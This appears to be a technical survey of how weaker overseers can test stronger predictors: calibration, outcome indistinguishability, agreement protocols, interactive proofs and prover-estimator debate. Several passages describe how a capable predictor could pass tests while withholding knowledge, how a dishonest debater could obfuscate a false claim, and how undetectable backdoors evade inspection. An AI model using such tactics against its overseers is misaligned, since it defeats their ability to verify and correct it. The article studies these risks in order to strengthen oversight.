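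If a small model predicts a large model's errors better than the large model's own probabilities do, the large model has a flaw simple enough for the small one to find and help correct. The large model may still have flaws too complex for the small model to detect. The comparison changes when the small model has extra information. For example, a hospital may have less computing power than the company that sold it a model trained on X-rays, but it has its doctors' notes, and a simple model that reads them may predict errors that no model could predict from the X-rays alone.

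### Language models and simple groups of questions

Recent measurements suggest that simple tests can reveal flaws of this kind in language models' confidence. Earlier results were mixed. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* cites one study in which large models were generally well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, judging by the probabilities they gave to each answer, and another in which older models, including GPT-2, were poorly calibrated when answering questions.

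*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that the models it tested were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A tester who can recognize hard questions could therefore predict the direction of the errors. But the tester must judge difficulty from the question itself. If we called a question hard because the model got it wrong, even a calibrated model would look overconfident on hard questions, for the same reason that the mayor's sunny days looked badly forecast.

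It is usually easier to tell whether a question has one right answer or several. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang and Ni, 2026) used 12,000 factual questions to compare 15 ways of measuring a model's confidence. As the number of correct answers increased, the models were right more often, but their measured confidence fell. Suppose a model knows all five Nordic countries and names one at random each time it is asked for one. It is always right, but two of its answers agree only a fifth of the time, so a method that measures confidence by agreement between answers would report about 20%. The problem was worse for larger models, which know more of the correct answers. Adding up the confidence of several likely answers largely corrected it. Part of the flaw is therefore in how people measure confidence, not in what the model knows.

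*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence in their answers to 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could know the answer to. The score was the mean squared difference between stated confidence and correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. The most accurate model did not have the best score, and several reasonably accurate models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly. The score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, and 200 questions in four categories are too few for a detailed test of calibration within groups.

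*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) aims to produce multicalibrated estimates of when a model is right, based on how consistent its answers are across several written chains of reasoning. It also cites findings that models leave things out of this reasoning and that training can encourage them to conceal information. A tester who reads the reasoning may therefore have less information than it seems.

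### Text that a small network cannot tell from the original

Training a language model lowers its *next-token loss*, which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) ask whether lowering this loss also makes the model's longer passages realistic. Their testers are recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a limited memory forward. A tester sees the beginning of a real document followed by k more tokens from either the same document or the model. Its advantage is an average over all positions in the documents.

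They prove that for every k, every tolerance ε, and every limit on the testers' size and running time, there is a simple way to train a model that passes. The method minimizes next-token loss over recurrent networks of a certain size, then repeats this with a slightly larger size. With probability at least 0.9, the loss barely improves, and no tester within the limits has an advantage above ε against the first model. If the testers have size at most s, the model has size on the order of k²·(s + k)/ε⁴, however long the documents are. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the model is roughly a million times the size of a large tester, ignoring constants.

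The proof shows how to use any successful tester to improve the model.

1. Suppose that a tester accepts the model's passages more often than real ones, by α. If it accepts them less often, swap its answers.
2. Cut the text into consecutive blocks of k tokens. The first cut can fall in k different places, so choose the one that gives the tester the largest advantage.
3. Within each block, multiply the probability of every passage that the tester accepts by e^(−α), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
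4. The next-token loss then falls by at least α²/(4k).

For example, suppose the tester accepts passages with an unclosed bracket, which make up 1% of real passages and 11% of the model's. Then α is 0.1, and one such step lowers the model's rate from 11% to about 10.1%. A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln(V), where V is the number of possible tokens, and the loss can't fall below zero. So at most 4k·ln(V)/ε² steps can each use an advantage of at least ε. With 100,000 possible tokens, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 46,000 steps.

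A slightly larger network can carry out the improvement, so nobody has to find the testers. As in the earlier argument about trained networks, this means a tester can succeed against the best network at only a limited number of sizes. Cao and Vempala pick the starting size at random from a list ten times as long as that number, so the method works with probability at least 0.9.

The theorem compares the model with its training text, not with the truth. Suppose the training text consists of answers to questions, and 30% of the answers are wrong in a way a small tester can recognize. A model must then give wrong answers about 30% of the time to pass with a small tolerance. The tester would have an advantage of 0.3 against a model that was always right.

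The testers also see only passages that continue real documents, so the theorem doesn't cover prompts unlike anything in the training text. It assumes that training finds the network with the smallest loss on the whole distribution of documents, but doesn't establish how much text this takes.

Another limit is the model's running time, which may grow exponentially with k. Some texts seem to make this unavoidable. If each document is a large number followed by its prime factors, the model has to factor the number to continue correctly, as the forecaster must in Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test.

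### Exchanging predictions until both sides agree

A doctor and a model may each have information the other lacks. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same beliefs and reason perfectly by the rules of probability cannot knowingly disagree about a probability. In 2005 Scott Aaronson bounded how many messages they need to come close to agreement. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect reasoning with a form of calibration that real people and programs could achieve.

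Each day, the model gives a prediction for a new case, the doctor replies with her own, and they take turns until two successive predictions differ by at most ε. The outcome is then revealed to both. *Conversation calibration* requires each side's predictions in a given round to be right on average for every combination of its own prediction and the one the other side has just made.

Suppose the model predicts 0.3 on some days and the doctor replies 0.6. If she is conversation calibrated, the outcome is 1 on 60% of those days, so replacing 0.3 with 0.6 lowers the mean squared error by 0.3² = 0.09. In the same way, every reply that differs from the previous prediction by more than ε lowers the error on those days by more than ε². If the two sides still differ by more than ε on a share δ of all days, another round lowers the overall error by more than δε². The error starts at no more than 1,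 so after 1/(δε²) rounds they agree to within ε on all but a share δ of the days. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is at most 1,000 rounds.

The doctor can name the treatment they consider best instead of stating probabilities. If both sides do this, 1/(δε) rounds are enough (100 in the example), regardless of the number of possible outcomes. Agreement here means that each side considers the other's choice at most ε worse than its own.

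Collina and colleagues give an efficient method that makes any model approximately conversation calibrated, whoever it talks to, but nobody can apply it to the doctor. If she and the model each have ten possible predictions, she has to be right on average for each of the 100 combinations in every round, and she could need years to see enough cases to learn this.

Agreement can also happen without any checking. A doctor who always repeats the model's prediction is conversation calibrated as long as the model is calibrated, and the conversation ends after one reply. Even honest and careful parties may stop too early. In the XOR example, if the model has only a and the doctor has only b, both predict 1/2 and agree at once, although they could predict every outcome with certainty by combining a and b.

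### Checkers who respond to how advice looks

How a model presents its advice may also change people's minds. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which altering the confidence displayed next to a model's answer changed people's judgements. A checker like this has no fixed rule for judging each case, because her answer also depends on the display. We can recover a fixed class of tests by treating the display as part of the input.

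Gao and colleagues do this with a system that chooses an action for each case. It either uses the AI's answer directly or asks a person, in which case it also chooses what to display and how to combine the two answers. The researchers learn a predictor of what happens under each action, including how people respond to each display. The predictor must give nearly the right average loss for every policy in a class and for the policy it recommends. The argument about swapping real and simulated outcomes then shows that the recommended policy is nearly as good as the best one in the class. The same predictor works for a whole family of losses and costs of asking a person, without retraining.

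The training data must include every action often enough. If the rarest action has probability γ and the tolerance is ε, the sample size in the guarantee is proportional to 1/(γ²ε²). With ten equally common actions and a tolerance of 0.05, this factor is 40,000.

Two experiments simulated people taking advice from an AI, using a model of behaviour fitted to real interactions, so the results depend on how well that model describes real people. In the first task, recognizing sarcasm, simulated people who saw the AI's advice unchanged were right 72.2% of the time, and adjusting the displayed confidence raised this to 73.3%. The AI alone was right 77.6% of the time. The best learned policy reached 80.6% and asked a person in only about 10% of cases. In the second task, about art, the learned policies hardly improved on the AI alone.

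The method finds displays that lower whatever loss its user supplies, and the mathematics doesn't require that loss to reward accuracy. If the loss penalized disagreement with the AI, a similar method would look for displays that make the checker agree.

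## What can be wrong with a stronger predictor that has passed, and can interaction reveal it?

Suppose a class contains every rule an overseer might use, and a predictor with far more computing power passes all the tests in that class. The predictor can still be badly wrong on some cases, or report much less than it could work out.

### What a pass leaves open

Let the outcome again be the parity of a long random string, which polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot guess noticeably better than chance. A predictor that can compute the parity can pass these circuits' tests in several ways, even if the tests take its predictions as input. It can always answer 1/2, give the parity only for strings that begin with 1 and answer 1/2 for the rest, or always give the parity. The mean squared errors are 0.25, 0.125 and 0 respectively, but no circuit in the class has a noticeable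 advantage in any of these cases. As with the two coins, passing shows neither how much a predictor can compute nor whether its predictions use all of it. Rothblum points out that the methods for learning predictors that pass can therefore also produce an incorrect model that no efficient inspection refutes.

The tolerance also lets a predictor pass when it is badly wrong in a small fraction of cases. Suppose a predictor gives the true probability in 99% of cases, but in the other 1% it predicts 0 and the outcome is always 1. Real and simulated data differ only in that 1%, so no test of a single case has an advantage above 0.01, however much computing power it uses. With a tolerance of 0.01, this predictor passes even though it is completely wrong in 10,000 of every million cases.

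A checker who compares many outcomes with the predictions would soon notice errors as blatant as these. The chance that 300 random cases include none of them is about 5%. But if the errors affect one case in a million, the checker needs about 3 million outcomes to have the same chance of finding one. Reducing the tolerance to one in a million may also require a much larger predictor, because the size bound of order s/ε² then allows the predictor to be 10¹² times as large as a test. Multicalibration measures errors relative to the size of a group, which helps only if some group in the class picks out the bad cases and is large enough for the guarantee to cover it.

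The errors may also follow a pattern that only a stronger observer can find. Suppose a lender's predictor gives every borrower in some group a 70% chance of repaying. Half of them have a 90% chance and the other half 50%, but telling the halves apart takes a computation that no test in the class can do, so the predictor passes. A broker who can do the computation then sends the lender 10,000 borrowers from the worse half. The lender expects 7,000 of them to repay, but only about 5,000 do. The broker has shifted the population in a way that the class of tests does not cover.

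### Scoring two predictors that both pass

The lender can't find the pattern, but can recognize a better predictor if someone offers one. For any predictor p,

E[(y − p)²] = E[p\*(1 − p\*)] + E[(p − p\*)²].

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the predictor, so it cancels when we subtract one predictor's mean squared error from another's. This leaves the difference in their mean squared distances to the true probabilities. The predictor with the lower error is therefore closer to p\*, even though nobody has observed p\*. In the example, predicting 70% for everyone has an error of 0.21, and a predictor that correctly gives 90% to one half and 50% to the other has an error of 0.17. A few hundred loans are usually enough to see the difference, and the lender doesn't need to understand how the better predictor works.

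Squared error is a proper loss, so a forecaster who is paid according to it earns most on average by reporting everything they know. But a single score doesn't show whether a better predictor exists. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, point out that predicting a 50% chance of rain every day looks equally good whether each day's weather is a matter of chance or God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time. If another forecaster does better on new days, we have to admit our model was wrong.

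An ignorant forecaster can pass many tests when tested alone, but tests that compare two forecasters are harder to pass. Roth and colleagues report that in 2008 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, and separately Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, found tests that use both forecasters' predictions and can distinguish one who announces the true probabilities from one who doesn't. Feinberg and Stewart's test uses the days on which one forecaster gives a particular probability and the other gives a different one. If there are many such days, we can tell from the outcomes that at least one forecaster is wrong.

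### Using disagreement as a test

Roth and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for correcting models. Suppose models A and B predict the risk of a disease, and their predictions differ by more than 0.2 for 20% of patients. A's prediction is higher for 12% of all patients, and B's is higher for the other 8%. In the larger group, A's predictions average 0.7 and B's average 0.4. We can look up what fraction of this group had the disease. Whatever that fraction is, at least one model is off by 0.15 or more on average, because the two averages are 0.3 apart.

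Suppose 45% had the disease. Then A is too high by 0.25 and B is too low by 0.05. Subtracting 0.25 from A's predictions for this group lowers A's mean squared error by 0.12 × 0.25² = 0.0075, by the same calculation as in the audit-and-update algorithm. If the corrected A and the original B still disagree about many patients, we repeat the procedure.

Each round lowers the error of one of the models by at least αε²/16, where ε is the smallest difference between their predictions that counts as a disagreement and α is the share of cases on which we tolerate one. This bound is half the αε²/8 derived in the proof, to allow for rounding. If both models start with an error of 0.15, ε is 0.2 and α is 0.1, there are at most 1,200 rounds. The procedure needs on the order of 1/(α³ε²) cases that neither model was trained on, or 25,000 here, ignoring constants and logarithms. This number doesn't depend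 on how complicated the models are.

The group where the models disagree is a test that the overseer may have been unable to construct without the second model. To use it, the overseer only has to run both models and compare their predictions. In the parity example, the constant prediction 1/2 passes every test in the class but fails when compared with a predictor that reports the parity. The outcome always matches the reported parity, so we can make the constant predictor exact with two corrections, raising its prediction to 1 where the other predictor gives 1 and lowering it to 0 where the other gives 0.

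The procedure stops when the models agree, which may happen long before their predictions are accurate. If two predictors both output 1/2 for every string, the procedure finds no disagreement to examine. This is true whether they cannot compute the parity or can compute it but don't report it. A third model may still expose the error. Roth and colleagues show how to settle such challenges with a single data set, where the number it can settle grows exponentially with its size.

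The models may still disagree about a few people after the procedure ends. Roth and colleagues imagine one such person, Kasey, who takes little comfort from hearing that the models agree about 99% of people. They reply that few people are in his position, so a panel of experts could examine each case, or an institution could use whichever prediction favours the person.

### Questioning the predictor

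An overseer can also query a predictor instead of waiting for a rival. Rothblum describes a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival. The board might see only patients' files and outcomes, or also the program's predictions for those patients. With more access, it could run the program on patients it chooses, or read the program's code.

The extra access can make passing much more demanding. The size bound of order s/ε² applies only to tests that are given just the files, outcomes and predictions. If a test may also run the predictor on q other cases, the known construction needs a size of about s multiplied by q raised to a power of order 1/ε², or order 100 when ε = 0.1. Some such increase may be unavoidable. If the known methods for counting groups of mutually connected points in a graph are nearly the fastest possible, then for some true probabilities, passing a set of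 quick tests takes nearly as much computation as computing the true probabilities. In such a case, a pass at least shows that the predictor uses a lot of computation.

An overseer who reads the code may still miss what is wrong. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection finds.

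### Proving that a learned rule is near the best

Suppose a company sells a client a diagnostic rule that misdiagnoses 15% of patients. The client can confirm that error rate with a modest sample. But *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) points out that the error rate doesn't show whether the rule is excellent or poor, because the best rule of its kind might misdiagnose 15% of patients or only 2%. A cryptographic proof that the company ran its training program correctly wouldn't show this either, because the training data may have been bad.

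The client, called the *verifier*, therefore exchanges messages with the company, called the *prover*. Both parties fix a class H of rules and a tolerance ε, and the protocol must meet two conditions with high probability.

- If the prover is honest, the verifier ends up with a rule whose error is within ε of the smallest error in H.
- Whatever a dishonest prover does, even with unlimited computing power, the verifier either rejects or ends up with such a rule.

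The hard part is convincing the verifier that every rule in H has a large error. Suppose the rules predict disease whenever a blood reading reaches some cutoff. The prover points out that 15% of all patients have the disease and a reading below 40, while another 15% don't have it and have a reading of 60 or more. A cutoff of 40 or higher misses everyone in the first group, and a lower cutoff wrongly diagnoses everyone in the second, so every cutoff has an error of at least 15%. The verifier checks both percentages on its own sample, and can then accept a rule with an error of 16% as nearly the best.

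A single cutoff is also easy to learn without help, so the prover reduces the data needed when there are d separate cutoffs, for instance one for each of d kinds of patient. The prover now sends a pair of shares for every cutoff. The verifier tests whether its sample fits the whole list instead of estimating each share separately, so the number of cases it needs grows with √d rather than d. In the original protocol, the accepted rule's error may be up to twice the smallest error in the class, plus ε. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) reports a later version without the factor of 2, which needs on the order of √d/ε^2.5 cases. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 32,000 cases, compared with a million for learning, ignoring constants. The paper also reports that, for any class of VC dimension d, every protocol needs at least on the order of √d/ε² cases, so an overseer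 still needs its own data even with a prover's help.

The prover may also have a better kind of data. In another protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover can look up the outcome for any string it chooses, while the verifier sees only random strings with their outcomes. H contains every function that is a weighted sum of a few parities, each taken over some of a string's bits. This covers many decision trees. Researchers believe that finding even one such parity from random strings is infeasible if some of the outcomes are wrong.

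The verifier runs a known search algorithm that needs outcomes for particular strings, and asks the prover for them. It designs its questions so that it already knows the answers to a random subset, and the prover can't tell which. If the prover answers 10% of the questions falsely and the verifier knows 50 of the answers, the chance that it catches no false answer is about 0.5%. A prover who knows the right parity therefore can't pass by offering the constant 1/2, because the verifier accepts only a rule that does nearly as well as the best in H. The guarantee is again relative to a class, so a prover can still withhold any knowledge that would not improve on the best rule in H.

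Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their protocol works for uniformly random strings. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) continues this work and, according to Shafer, has results for circuits with few layers and for functions that depend on only a few input bits. But interaction doesn't always reduce the number of cases a verifier needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class for which a verifier who must end up with a rule from the class needs as many cases as a learner, up to a logarithmic factor.

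### Debating claims that neither side can settle

These protocols need outcomes to check against. Many questions have none, and a person can judge only small parts of the argument for an answer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate such questions. One system breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim.

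A dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose it claims that a large number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors, up to the square root, into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The opponent can use a quick primality test to learn that at least one of these claims is false, but finding the false one means factoring the number. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

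In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the opponent, now called the *estimator*, only has to give probabilities for the smaller claims, and the prover has to find a mistake in those probabilities. In the example, the estimator answers that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, but a 0% chance that all ten are true and therefore that the number is prime.

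A round then goes as follows.

1. The prover picks one of the claims and states whether the estimator's 90% is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover breaks this claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The protocol draws answers from the new probabilities and works out whether they make the chosen claim true (1) or false (0). In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the draw.
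4. If the prover answered "too low", it gains this result minus 0.9. If it answered "too high", it gains the opposite amount.

If the prover can't locate the factor, saying "too low" gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so the average gain is 0. The gain is again w·(y − p), with the prover as the bettor. Later rounds have larger stakes.

The proof relies on outcome indistinguishability, with the estimator as the predictor and small circuits that query the prover as the tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that these tests cannot distinguish some estimator's probabilities from the true answers, so a dishonest prover gains almost nothing from the rounds. They construct this estimator by correcting its probabilities whenever a test succeeds, much as in the audit-and-update algorithm. Nobody can run this construction, since each correction requires the true answers.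 It shows only that a suitable estimator exists and how large it needs to be, so training would have to find it some other way. The size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round, and this factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

### When a true argument loses

A true claim can also fail under the same probabilities. Suppose the number is prime and the prover can check every range, but the estimator gives the same answer as before. The estimator is completely wrong about the number but off by only 0.1 on each range, so the prover can expose only a small error whichever range it picks.

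Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The argument about ten ranges has ρ = 10, because ten errors of 0.1 are enough to overturn it. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence can be much more stable. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive findings must be overturned to remove the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. The original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers, who later joined as authors, found and corrected it. The corrected version, from July 2026, limits the error in each claim's own probability instead of its probability given the other claims.

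With d levels of smaller claims, an honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average if it can answer every claim that comes up. A prover that is right about a fraction c of the questions earns at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η against a suitable estimator, whose size grows with 1/η². For ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest prover earns at least about 0.0039, and one that is right 90% of the time earns at most about 0.0035 + η. Telling them apart requires η well below 0.0004, so the estimator's size includes a factor of several million.

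Unstable arguments lose even if they are correct. This protects the judge from obfuscation, but it excludes many mathematical proofs, where a single wrong step ruins the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a machine proof checker for mathematical claims and debate for less exact ones.

The guarantee is also an average over questions. Suppose training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover, and the conditions on arguments hold for nearly all questions. Then the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ε = 0.01, it could still get almost 50,000 questions in a million wrong.

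### Whether the opponent is needed

Experiments from 2023 and 2024 suggest that hearing an adviser's opponent helps people and weaker models judge answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges were more accurate when two models argued for opposing answers than when they heard from a single adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time. In sessions with human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. These experiments did not use the prover–estimator protocol.

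In theory, a single prover may be enough. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies a model where only the prover holds the evidence for its claim. It proves that a single-prover protocol can replace any debate with an efficient honest opponent and keep the same guarantees. The paper uses this result to show that its limits on keeping the evidence secret in single-prover protocols also apply to debates.

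*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests such a protocol. The verifier saves the prover's state and restores it before every question, so the prover can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. Like the prover–estimator debate, the protocol assumes that the computation is robust. In experiments that took majority votes over small random parts of 50 images, checking the largest computations took the verifier less work than doing them directly. But the researchers had selected images that met the robustness assumption, and the verifier could have estimated these majorities without a prover by sampling about as many parts itself. The prover did about 60 times the work of doing the largest computations directly.
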